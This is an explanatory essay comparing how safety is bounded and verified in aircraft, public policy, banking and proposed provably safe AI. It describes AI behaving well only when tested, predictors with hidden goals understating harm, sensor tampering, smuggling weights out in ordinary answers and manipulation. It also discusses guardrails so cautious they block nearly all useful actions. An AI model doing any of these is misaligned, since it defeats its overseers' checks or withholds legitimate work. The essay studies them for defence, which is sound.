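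The inequality also gives a rough way to read test results. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) measured a verifier that checked agents' finished work on simulated retail tasks. The verifier wrongly approved 39 per cent of the invalid outcomes and rejected 17 per cent of the correct ones. Its false approvals and lost usefulness add up to 56 per cent, so the evidence must separate valid from invalid work by at least 44 percentage points. If it separated them by only 44 points, cutting false approvals to 5 per cent would mean rejecting at least 51 per cent of the correct work.

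Wan and colleagues describe other ways to keep the system safe when better evidence is not available. Designers can rule out the harmful situation in advance, for instance by running the agent where it has no access to confidential files. The monitor can limit the agent to actions that are safe in both situations, such as sending a summary already cleared for release. If no such action exists, the monitor has to hand over to a fallback.

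For an office agent, the fallback is often a person who reviews the blocked action. Solko-Breslin and colleagues warn that frequent requests for review cause approval fatigue and defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent. A risk bound that reaches 100 per cent on long runs would produce many such requests.

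## Public policies whose effects can be bounded but not forecast

A government may never find out what effect a policy had, even afterwards. If it offers job training and 60 per cent of the trainees find work, nobody can observe how many of them would have found work without the training. Enrolling more trainees doesn't help, because nobody can observe that for them either.

Researchers usually arrive at a single figure for a policy's effect by making strong assumptions about the missing outcomes. Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, proposed instead reporting the full range of effects consistent with the data and with assumptions people find believable. Economists call this *partial identification*. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) traces such bounds back to 1934, though economists began to study them systematically only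 in the 1990s.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

Suppose that half of a population joins a programme, and that each person either succeeds or fails. Among the joiners 60 per cent succeed, and among the others 40 per cent. The effect of the programme is the success rate if everyone joined minus the success rate if nobody did. Two of the numbers needed to calculate it are missing:

- u, the share of the others who would have succeeded if they had joined
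- v, the share of the joiners who would have succeeded if they had stayed out

The effect is then

(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × u) − (0.5 × v + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.1 + 0.5u − 0.5v

Without any assumptions, u and v can each be anything from 0 to 1. The effect is lowest, at −0.4, when u is 0 and v is 1, and highest, at +0.6, when u is 1 and v is 0. So the programme might lower the success rate by as much as 40 percentage points or raise it by as much as 60. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes these bounds as sharp, meaning that every value between them is consistent with the data.

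The range is always exactly 100 percentage points wide. In the worst case, the programme caused every failure among joiners and would have made every non-joiner who succeeded fail. Those groups are 20 + 20 = 40 per cent of the population. In the best case, it caused every success among joiners and would have made every non-joiner who failed succeed. Those groups are 30 + 30 = 60 per cent. Everyone belongs to exactly one of the four groups, so the two percentages always add up to 100.

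Neither percentage can be negative, so the range always includes zero, and the data alone can't show whether a programme helps or harms. Even if every joiner succeeded and everyone else failed, the range would run from 0 to 1. Before anyone collects data, the effect could lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so the data still halve the range.

### Narrowing the range with assumptions

Each assumption about the missing outcomes restricts u and v. The table adds assumptions one at a time.

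| Assumption | u | v | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.4 to 0.6 |
| The programme harms nobody | 0.4 to 1 | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 |
| Also, joiners would have done at least as well as the others in any case | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Joiners and others would have done equally well in any case | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The first assumption can fail, because a training course can harm someone who would otherwise have spent the time finding a job. The second is plausible if the most motivated people sign up, but less plausible if officials send the people who are struggling most. The last row is the difference between the two success rates. Random assignment justifies treating this difference as an estimate of the effect, provided that everyone follows their assignment and nobody drops out. If joiners are merely likely to be the stronger group, the difference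 is the largest possible effect.

Researchers can also combine bounds from different groups. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose records bound the survival rate under a treatment at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If the three sets of patients would respond alike, the true rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The first clinician's range is the narrowest, but leaving it out would not change this result.

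The more a researcher assumes, the less believable the conclusion becomes, a trade-off Manski calls the *law of decreasing credibility*. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) therefore recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the range of possible effects, so that readers can stop at the last assumption they believe.

### Young offenders in Utah

Manski and Nagin (1998), in *Bounding Disagreements about Treatment Effects*, applied the method to sentencing. Tabarrok (2008), in *Manski Bounds*, sets out their figures for 13,197 young offenders in Utah in the early 1970s. Judges sent 11 per cent of them to residential treatment, and 77 per cent of those reoffended within two years. Among the rest, 59 per cent did. The simple comparison suggests that residential treatment raises reoffending by 18 percentage points, but judges may have sent the young people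 who were already most likely to reoffend. Without assumptions, the effect lies between −0.56 and +0.44. (The rounded percentages here give −0.55 to +0.45.)

Manski and Nagin then tried two opposite assumptions about the judges. Under the first, judges give each offender whichever sentence makes reoffending less likely. Residential treatment could then have helped only the 11 per cent who received it, so sending everyone could lower reoffending only slightly. Under the second, judges choose residential treatment for the offenders who are most likely to reoffend under either sentence. The effect can then be no larger than the simple difference, as with the motivated joiners.

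Under either assumption alone, every group's range in the table still included zero. Manski and Nagin therefore also assumed that the treatment works equally well in every district, and combined the districts' ranges as in the example of the clinicians. Positive numbers in the table mean more reoffending, and the last two columns include the assumption about districts.

| Earlier referrals | Offenders | No assumptions | Judges choose the more effective sentence | Judges send the likeliest reoffenders |
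|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,406 | −0.48 to 0.52 | 0.06 to 0.46 | −0.43 to 0.03 |
| One | 2,719 | −0.65 to 0.35 | 0.07 to 0.19 | −0.59 to −0.08 |
| Two or more | 3,072 | −0.65 to 0.35 | 0.02 to 0.06 | −0.62 to −0.11 |

Residential treatment increases reoffending in all three groups if judges choose well, but reduces it among everyone with an earlier referral if judges send the offenders most likely to reoffend to treatment. Tabarrok concludes that the results depend much more on the assumptions than on the data. Still, the analysis turns a dispute about the treatment's effects into one about how judges choose sentences, which researchers can study directly.

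### Gun-carrying laws in Virginia

In 1989 Virginia, unlike neighbouring Maryland, passed a right-to-carry law, which entitles gun owners who meet basic criteria to carry a concealed weapon. Between 1988 and 1990 the murder rate per 100,000 people rose from 7.75 to 8.81 in Virginia and from 9.63 to 11.55 in Maryland.

Manski and Pepper (2015), in *How Do Right-To-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates*, show that murder rates in Virginia and Maryland before and after Virginia's right-to-carry law support three different estimates of its effect. If Virginia's rate would otherwise have stayed at its 1988 level, the law added 1.06 murders per 100,000 people. If it would have matched Maryland's, the law prevented 2.74. If it would have risen by as much as Maryland's did, the law prevented 0.86.

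None of the three assumptions of equality held exactly in the years before the law, so Manski and Pepper instead set limits on how large the differences could be. To fit the murder rates from 1970 to 1988, the limits had to be at least 2.0 for changes in Virginia over time and 2.7 for the gap between the states. With these minimum limits, the law prevented between 0.04 and 0.94 murders per 100,000 people in 1990. But the result is fragile, because raising the second limit from 2.7 to 2.8 makes the range include zero.

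Bounds based on plausible assumptions can also contradict each other. One assumption is that, without the law, Virginia's burglary rate would have stayed within a fixed distance of its 1988 level. This implies that the law prevented at least 212 burglaries per 100,000 people in 2005. Another assumption limits how differently the rates in Virginia and Maryland could change, and it implies an effect between 24 fewer burglaries and 248 more per 100,000 people. These ranges do not overlap, so at least one of the assumptions is false. Manski and Pepper doubt the first, because Maryland's rate had fallen by 45 per cent by 2005.

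All of these figures describe the law's past effects in Virginia. A state considering such a law now would also have to assume that the effects would be similar there and in the future. Manski and Pepper say that their results do not answer whether this is so.

### Choosing when the range includes zero

Many statisticians have found such ranges too wide to be useful. In 1954 William Cochran and two colleagues suggested a similarly cautious treatment of surveys that some people had not answered, but by 1977 Cochran had decided that the resulting error limits were too large. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) says that worst-case bounds are often uninteresting in practice because they include zero.

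Manski replies that if believable assumptions give a wide range, researchers should admit that they cannot draw a stronger conclusion. Better mathematics cannot narrow the no-assumptions range, because every effect in it fits the data. This differs from the first bounds on the Lorenz system, which were loose until a better certificate tightened them.

A more limited criticism is that the range can leave out useful information. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) points out that two datasets can give the same range even though one clearly shows a benefit for some of the people, and recommends reporting both the range and the effect on that subgroup. Manski objects to studies that report only the subgroup effect, because a government usually has to decide for everyone. Reporting both seems to meet this objection, as long as readers do not mistake the subgroup's result for the whole population's.

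A government still has to decide on a social programme when the range of possible effects includes zero, and rejecting the programme may harm people, unlike rejecting a wing design. In the worked example, enrolling everyone would give a success rate between 30 and 80 per cent, and enrolling nobody between 20 and 70 per cent. A verifier that approved only policies shown to do no harm would refuse the programme, because it could lower the success rate by 40 points. By the same standard, the verifier would also have to refuse to keep people out, because that could lower the rate by 60 points.

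The *maximin* rule picks the option with the best worst case. Here that is enrolling everyone, with a worst case of 30 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for enrolling nobody. Manski prefers *minimax regret*, which picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the difference between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. The maximum regret is 40 points for enrolling everyone and 60 for enrolling nobody, so this rule also favours the programme.

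The planner can do better by splitting the population. In Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, the share to enrol is the largest possible benefit divided by the sum of the largest possible benefit and the largest possible harm:

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 60 per cent

If the programme turns out to be as good as possible, the planner has wrongly left out 40 per cent of people and loses 0.4 × 60 = 24 points. If it is as bad as possible, the planner has wrongly enrolled 60 per cent and loses 0.6 × 40 = 24 points. The largest regret falls from 40 points to 24. (These figures ignore the cost of the programme.)

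Splitting people at random also creates an experiment, so the planner can adjust the shares for later groups as evidence accumulates. Critics object that a random split treats equal people unequally. Manski answers that everyone starts with the same chance of getting each treatment, but accepts that they end up with different ones.

The evidence may also come from a small trial that does not quite match the population. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), in a simple case, a planner using minimax regret should follow the trial's result if the possible mismatch is small compared with the sampling error. As the possible mismatch grows, the planner should partly randomise, and if it is severe enough, should decide as if there had been no trial. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) works out approximate rules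 for harder cases, such as combining several experiments.

None of these rules guarantees a good outcome. Minimax regret depends on the ends of the range but not on how likely they are, so a planner who can defend a set of probabilities may prefer to maximise the expected result. Manski accepts that a planner can call the choice reasonable but not optimal, and that the rules do not cover possibilities nobody has thought of.

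A wide range is sometimes enough to make a decision. If the planner accepts the first two assumptions in the worked example, the effect lies between 0 and 0.2. The programme is then at least as good as leaving people out, so the planner can approve it without knowing how much it helps.

### A severe recession as a design load

Bank regulators, like aircraft engineers, rely on a safety margin. For a bank, that margin is its capital, which is roughly the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. Losses use up capital before they reach depositors. Regulators measure capital as a percentage of the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Nobody can forecast the next financial crisis, so the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how much capital each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession.

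In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10 per cent, house prices fall by 30 per cent and share prices fall by 58 per cent. The Federal Reserve (2026) estimated that the 32 banks in the test would lose nearly $708 billion. Their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8 to 11.2 per cent at its lowest point, above the required minimum of 4.5 per cent.

The test result normally determines how much capital a bank must hold above the 4.5 per cent minimum. A bank whose ratio would fall by 4 points needs a ratio of roughly 8.5 per cent before any recession starts. The 2026 result did not change the requirements, because the Federal Reserve had frozen them until 2027 while it revised its models (Federal Reserve, 2026).

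A bank that can survive this recession can presumably survive a milder one of the same kind, but a different kind of shock may still ruin it. In both the 2025 and 2026 scenarios, interest rates fall, as they usually do in a recession, which raises the value of bonds that banks already own. For example, a ten-year bond paying 1.5 per cent gains about a tenth of its value if market rates fall to 0.5 per cent, and loses about a fifth if they rise to 4 per cent.

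Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies and their investors, failed in March 2023 after interest rates rose sharply in 2022. It had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and invested much of the new money in long-dated securities. The Federal Reserve's review found that the bank had protected itself against falling rates and removed its hedges against rising ones. On 8 March SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities and planned to raise new capital. Most of its deposits were above the insured limit, and customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, but regulators closed it that day.

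SVB had never taken the Federal Reserve's stress test. Its first would have been in 2024, according to the Federal Reserve. Under the rules before Congress and the regulators relaxed them in 2018 and 2019, SVB would have taken the test every year starting in 2020.

An earlier stress test might not have caught the problem, because the severe scenarios of those years combined a recession with low or falling interest rates, which would have made SVB's bonds look safer. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* reports the argument that ordinary supervision was more likely to reveal the bank's weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that examiners should have looked closely at the risk from rising rates (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023).

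SVB's capital also looked adequate. At the end of 2022 its ratio was 12.1 per cent, against a requirement of 7 per cent including the standard buffer. The rules let the bank leave out unrealised losses on securities it might sell, but counting them would have lowered the ratio only to 10.4 per cent. A capital requirement gives limited protection against a run, because a bank has to pay departing depositors in cash whatever its ratio.

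From July 2022, the bank repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could meet withdrawals. The Federal Reserve found that managers arranged more funding too slowly and switched to less conservative assumptions. They had already responded to a breach of an interest-rate limit in April 2022 by changing the model's assumptions about how long deposits would stay. Both changes in assumptions lowered the measured risk without making the bank safer.

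## Proposals to bound the harm a powerful AI could do

Silicon Valley Bank reduced its measured risk by changing the assumptions in its models. Bounding the harm a powerful AI could do raises the same problem on a larger scale, because the assumptions must describe whatever part of the world the AI can affect. The AI may also be better than its overseers at finding errors in those assumptions.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers should nevertheless have to certify such systems at least as strictly as aircraft or nuclear plants. They doubt that testing could ever be enough, because testers can miss serious faults and an AI that recognises a test might behave well only during tests. They propose a check with three parts:

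- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the AI or its output meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not

The AI can remain a black box. The world model is necessary because most harms are outcomes, which a verifier can't detect from the AI's output alone. For example, whether advice is harmful depends on what happens when someone follows it.

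### Leaving human behaviour open

An accurate and readable model of human behaviour would itself be close to a human-level AI. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest a deliberately imprecise model, which lists what each person might do without assigning probabilities. The verifier must show that the specification holds for every possibility on the list.

Suppose an AI that runs a town's water supply plans to stop the flow into a tank for eight hours of maintenance. The tank holds 1,000 cubic metres. In the world model, residents use between 40 and 90 cubic metres an hour, and the rate can vary in any way within that range. The pump has at most a 1 per cent chance of failing to restart, in which case a repair takes up to four hours.

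In the worst case, residents use 720 cubic metres during the stoppage. The remaining 280 would last only about three hours at that rate, so a failed pump could leave the town without water. The verifier can bound the chance of this at 1 per cent. If the specification allows only 0.1 per cent, the verifier must refuse the plan. A seven-hour stoppage would leave 370 cubic metres, enough to last through the longest repair, so the verifier could approve that plan without forecasting actual water use.

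Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Trained simulators that nobody can inspect rank near the bottom, causal models audited by experts rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. One system can combine several kinds, with a strict model of its sensors and a loose one of the people around it.

A proof about the model applies to the world only while the model is right. If the chance that it is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

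(1 − ε)^n

For 1,000 steps, this is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but only 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. One remedy is to authorise an AI for a limited period and then verify it again. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor to look for signs that the model has failed, and a trustworthy backup to take over if it does, much as in the Simplex architecture.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

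Dalrymple developed these ideas at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of ambitious research. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a £59 million budget for the agency's Safeguarded AI programme.

Much of the early work is mathematical. ARIA asked its theory teams to define languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models, specifications and proof certificates. The teams are meant to produce a single definition as long as a dissertation. Other parts of the programme cover applications and a software platform for maintaining the models and checking the proofs. Some theory projects have closed, including Vanessa Kosoy's on learning-theoretic AI safety. Others are still active, such as Mirco Giacobbe's on *supermartingale certificates*, which do for random systems roughly what Lyapunov functions do for predictable ones.

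The programme's emphasis seems to have changed. The theory teams' brief describes eventually verifying "Safeguarded AI systems" against the world models. The programme now aims to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical software and the machinery it controls. In September 2026 its open funding was for cybersecurity, and ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* still listed the programme as open in early December. Using AI to prove that other systems are safe is a more modest goal than proving that a powerful AI is safe, and it mostly concerns systems that engineers designed and can describe.

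### Acting on the most worrying plausible theory

When no one can write down a single trustworthy world model, a verifier could consider many. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to consulting a committee of experts whose theories all fit the evidence, where one expert is right but nobody knows which. If the verifier acts on the committee's highest estimate of harm, that estimate is at least as high as the correct expert's.

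Real theories are not equally plausible, so the verifier weights them by Bayes' rule. A theory's probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by how well it predicted the data. The verifier ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. Then

P(harm, under the true theory) ≤ the largest P(harm) under any theory kept

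With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every action at all times, as long as α is less than δ times the starting probability of the true theory.

Suppose four theories have probabilities of 60, 30, 9 and 1 per cent, and the chance that an action causes harm under these theories is 1, 2, 30 and 90 per cent, respectively. The weighted average chance of harm is 4.8 per cent, but the bound depends on α.

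| α | Theories kept | Bound on the chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | The first two | 2% |
| 0.05 | The first three | 30% |
| 0.005 | All four | 90% |

The proof tracks the probability of the true theory as data arrive. Misleading data can lower this probability, but its reciprocal never rises on average. The chance that the reciprocal ever grows to 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ, because otherwise the average would rise. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its starting value. In that case, if α is smaller than δ times the starting probability, the true theory always stays in the set, since the combined probability in the test cannot exceed 1.

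The data do not have to be independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it observes. Wan and colleagues' monitor for AI agents needs a list of situations that includes the true one throughout a run, and this approach is one way to build that list.

Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler bound for independent data. It uses only the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm, which is the third theory in the example. This bound holds once there is enough data, but the theorem does not specify how much is needed.

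### Exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on an agent that repeatedly chose among ten imaginary slot machines. Each machine had a random selection of ten features. The reward was the number of the machine's features that appeared on a hidden list, plus random noise. If the reward exceeded a set limit, the machine exploded and the episode ended. The agent preferred machines with high expected rewards, so it tended to choose the dangerous ones.

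A guardrail blocked any choice whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a threshold. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 choices each, the results depended strongly on α. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. Values close to 0 made it block almost everything, so the agent was safe but earned little. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the weighted average of all the theories.

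There were 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, so a 95 per cent guarantee required α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The theorem guaranteed nothing in the middle range, where the guardrail let the agent earn something.

Even a guardrail with access to the hidden list did badly when it allowed each choice up to a 10 per cent chance of causing an explosion. If every choice carried that much risk, 93 per cent of full-length episodes would end in an explosion.

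The over-caution could be much worse outside a toy problem. Suppose a theory's starting probability halves with every extra bit needed to write it down. A theory 1,000 bits long then starts at about 10^−301, and α must be smaller still. Evidence can eliminate many rivals, since a rival's weight relative to the true theory halves with each observation to which it gave half as much probability. But evidence can't eliminate a rival that matches the true theory on everything observed so far and predicts that the next untried action will cause a disaster. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could show the agent which actions are harmless.

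Keeping such rival theories can also be useful. Suppose one theory predicts harm and another predicts only that a sensor will record harm. The two agree as long as the sensor works, so no data from a working sensor can distinguish them. If α is small enough, the verifier keeps both, and an agent could avoid tampering with the sensor if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

### A predictor trained to be disinterested

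For any realistic problem, a neural network would have to estimate these probabilities, and it could make errors that matter. In the worst case, the network would develop goals during training and understate the harm of actions that serve them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method meant to make this unlikely.

The predictor's training data label most text as something somebody said. The predictor can then learn why a person might write that a drug is safe without itself treating the claim as true. Training never rewards it for what happens after people use its answers. A separate guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by at least a set amount.

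Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the odds of harm too far. They group all possible predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal Bayesian ones. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C the largest factor by which training increases that share in any group. Then, at every stage of training,

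P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

The share of dangerous predictors is at most C × R in every group, so it is at most C × R overall. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

Nobody can compute R or C in practice, so the argument depends on reasons to think both are small. C should be small because training does not reward harmful consequences. R should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues consider a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them. If one predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 mistakes.

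They present this figure as an illustration. It is so small because it assumes independence, which the theorem doesn't. A predictor with one general blind spot, such as failing to recognise gradual emotional dependence, could approve all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If one predictor in a hundred had that blind spot, R would be at least 1 per cent. AI agents that run the same redaction tool twice face the same problem, because both runs can miss the same thing.

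The bound applies to the harm an ideal reasoner would expect given the available data, so it does not cover dangers that can't be inferred from those data. It also does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on the predictor. Someone must also show that the risks from many individually acceptable answers don't add up to an unacceptable risk, as the small risks from merged files can.

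Red teams, who search for ways to make a system fail, could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but they can't prove the claim this way.

This approach accepts much of the parity argument, since the predictor has to forecast an action's consequences, perhaps as well as the agent that proposed it. If the case for the approach holds, the predictor is more trustworthy than the agent because its training did not favor any outcome over another.

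### Missing models of bodies and societies

The most obvious objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody has an adequate model of the things people most want to protect. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a whole cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with a deliberately minimal set of genes. A human body has tens of trillions of far more complicated cells, and some infections take years to cause harm. There are no accepted equations for simulating persuasion or politics.

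One reply is that engineers can design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify existing ones. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a plan by two of their co-authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, that starts with simple sensors, memory chips and processors. Each part would come with a proof about its physical behaviour, and engineers would combine the parts into larger systems with proofs of their own. Proofs about hardware matter because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. This is a good answer for machines, but it doesn't extend to patients or electorates, because engineers can't redesign them to be verifiable.

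Another reply is that a bound can be sound without an accurate simulation. A verifier can start with a crude model that allows more outcomes than the real system does, then use more computing time to tighten the bound. This worked for the Lorenz system, but its equations were already known. More computing can reduce looseness that comes from the mathematics, but it can't make up for missing measurements. Missing measurements are also why no-assumptions bounds on the effects of public policies stay wide.

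An imprecise world model must also still distinguish safe actions from harmful ones. If an AI writes software and the model can't distinguish secure code from code with a hidden security flaw, a sound verifier would have to reject all of the AI's code. A model that could distinguish them might need nearly as much skill as the AI that wrote the code, in which case the parity argument would apply again.

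Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is incomplete, because a verifier can't use an accurate model hidden inside a neural network it can't inspect. They also point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well, so a world model may be simpler than the AI that acts in it. But checking whether a chess move is safe still requires working out what could follow from it, and knowing the rules doesn't make that easy.

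A stronger answer is to choose specifications that depend on only a small part of the world. Proving that an AI can't send data outside a particular channel requires a model of the computer and its connections, but not of biology or human psychology.

Even if the method works, a developer whose AI must wait for a proof, or refuses many safe requests, may lose customers to a less careful one. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most of the work would come at the beginning, because developers could reuse specifications and verification tools for each new AI, whereas they have to repeat thorough testing every time. This would reduce the work of checking, but the AI would still refuse some useful actions. Aircraft makers accept heavier wings partly because regulators would not let them sell lighter ones, and a safety requirement for AI would probably need similar enforcement.

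### AI as a supplier of proofs

In 2024 the shortage of proofs looked like one of the main obstacles. Specialists were scarce, and proving even simple properties of ordinary software took them a lot of work. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested training an AI to write the proofs. It would learn only mathematics and computer science, and it could act only by submitting statements and proofs to a proof checker.

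By late 2026, AI systems were writing long machine-checked proofs in research mathematics. Proofs about software or a water network are different, often with more tedious cases and fewer deep ideas, but the shortage of people who can write them is now a much smaller obstacle.

A proof can be safely accepted even from a hostile AI, as long as the proof checker is correct. People can write a checker in a few hundred lines of code, and it accepts a proof only if every step follows. A verifier could therefore require the agent that proposes a plan to prove that the plan is safe, and would then have only the easier job of checking the proof. This is a strong reply to the computational part of the parity argument.

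A proof checker confirms only that the proof supports the stated theorem. That is usually enough in mathematics, but a theorem about a water network might assume that residents use between 40 and 90 cubic metres an hour, and no proof can show that they will. An AI that can prove almost anything provable may make a faulty model more dangerous, because it could find a plan that is safe in the model only because the model leaves something out.

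The specification has the same weakness. "Harm" is hard to define, so designers often replace it with something measurable. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the substitute may match people's judgement in ordinary situations but fail once a capable AI optimises for it. AI can also help here, by criticising a draft specification or finding cases where two versions give different results, but people still have to decide which version they want. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous concept like harm must be incomplete.

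### A DNA order and a conversation

Young instead proposes relying on physical limits that hold whatever the software does. These work best when a harm can occur only through a channel with limited capacity. Suppose an AI's *weights*, the numbers that define it, take up a terabyte, and the only connection out of the building can carry a megabyte a day. Copying the weights out would take about 2,700 years, or 270 if the AI could compress them to a tenth of their size. The bound holds regardless of the AI's goals or intelligence, but only if there is no other way out.

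The same bound is almost useless for a popular chatbot. If the service sends out 100 gigabytes a day, a terabyte could leave in ten days, hidden among ordinary answers. The limit is effective only where the AI's legitimate work needs much less capacity than the theft would need.

DNA synthesis is another chokepoint, because someone who designs a dangerous virus on a computer still needs physical DNA, which usually means using a synthesis machine or ordering from a company that has one. Dalrymple and colleagues think machines that provably cannot make certain known pathogens are achievable fairly soon. The specification is a list of forbidden sequences, and the world model only has to describe the machine.

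They also propose a much more ambitious AI that would keep the risk of harmful uses of any sequence below a conservative limit. The objection about missing biology applies to this proposal, because the AI would need a model of how molecular structures cause disease. A list protects only against the pathogens on it. A broader rule that also refused everything resembling a listed pathogen would catch more, but it would delay some orders for vaccine research, which a person would have to review.

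Manipulation can't be blocked at a separate checkpoint, because an AI that manipulates people does it through the same conversations in which it helps them, and a message that comforts one reader may harm another. A model that allows for every possible human reaction can't certify any message as safe, just as a robot that allows for every possible movement in a crowd can't find a safe path. Narrowing the range of reactions requires a forecast of how people respond, and small errors add up across a large audience. If the best available bound on the probability of serious harm were one in 10,000 per conversation, a million conversations could seriously harm up to 100 people on average.

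## Comparing the cases: what checking cost and how loose the bounds were

The eight cases set bounds on very different things, and the checking ranged from a line of arithmetic to two years of testing. In this table, "certificate" means any evidence the verifier relies on, including test results.

| Case | What was bounded | Who supplied the certificate | Cost of checking beside planning | How loose the bound was | Assumption that failed or could fail |
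|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft wing | Load it can survive | The manufacturer | High, but designers need most of the same calculations | 1.5 times the largest expected load | Strength does not fade with use (failed on the Comet) |
| Reactor accident | Peak cladding temperature | The operator | One pessimistic calculation per break, or 59 simulations | Hundreds of degrees with stacked assumptions | The sea stays below the design height (failed at Fukushima) |
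| Collision-avoidance networks | Distance between two aircraft | Researchers, using verification tools | Up to 227 processor-hours, against a fraction of a second to run a network | Sometimes too loose to prove anything | Pilots respond promptly |
| Fighter jet | Clearance after an automatic pull-up | The engineers who designed the pull-up | A few seconds of simulated flight, whoever is flying | Meant to act within 1.5 seconds of the last moment | Navigation data are valid (failed in South Korea) |
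| Self-driving car | Gap to the car ahead | Mobileye's researchers | One line of arithmetic, against a planner trained in large simulators | 42 to 83 m, where drivers keep about 43 m | The car ahead brakes no harder than assumed |
| AI agents | Chance that a tool call breaks a rule | The monitor itself | 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per task | Tight on small tasks, but 100 per cent after merging 20 files with a 5 per cent risk each | Attackers cannot change the error rates |
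| Public policy | Average effect of a programme | Researchers | A little algebra, once the data exist | 100 percentage points wide without further assumptions | Whatever narrows the range, such as a belief about how judges choose sentences |
| Provably bounded AI | Chance that an action causes harm | The AI or a trained predictor | Unknown at full scale | In a toy test, the guarantee held only where the guardrail blocked almost everything | The world model and the definition of harm leave nothing out |

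Checking took little work where the verifier examined something simpler than the generator, such as one standard pull-up or the distance to the next car. It took a lot of work where the verifier had to analyse the generator itself, as with the collision-avoidance networks. The parity argument is therefore wrong, since checking can take far less work than planning or far more.

The three assumptions marked as failed were all claims about a machine or its surroundings. Rechecking the arithmetic would not have exposed any of them.

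### Wentworth, Christiano and a pile of sand

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people trust checking because they have easily checked problems in mind. Computer scientists call this class *NP*, the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" when given the right evidence. Checking is easier than solving within NP, but Wentworth finds this unimpressive because the class contains only problems that are easy to check.

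Wentworth's counterexample is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Anyone can write such a program, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide for every program whether it will halt.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that this compares an easy case of making something with the hardest cases of checking it. Someone who wants a pile of sand over 6 inches tall can make one of 12 inches, and anybody can see that it is tall enough. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments and a decision about what "tall" means, but the customer can ask for a taller pile instead. Christiano would likewise reject a program that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and halts only if it finds one.

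Wentworth answered that borderline cases are only part of the problem. A verifier has to handle every possible input, and an adversary will look for inputs that fool both the verifier's method and the verifier. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. If the penalty for missing an error were death, almost nobody would feel competent to review.

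Christiano replied that by that standard nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. He accepted that an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to guard everywhere, but proposed using verification a second time. Finding a security flaw may be extremely hard, but confirming one that someone else has found is usually easy, and AI systems could do the finding. He asked for an example of a flaw that remained hard to confirm after someone had pointed it out.

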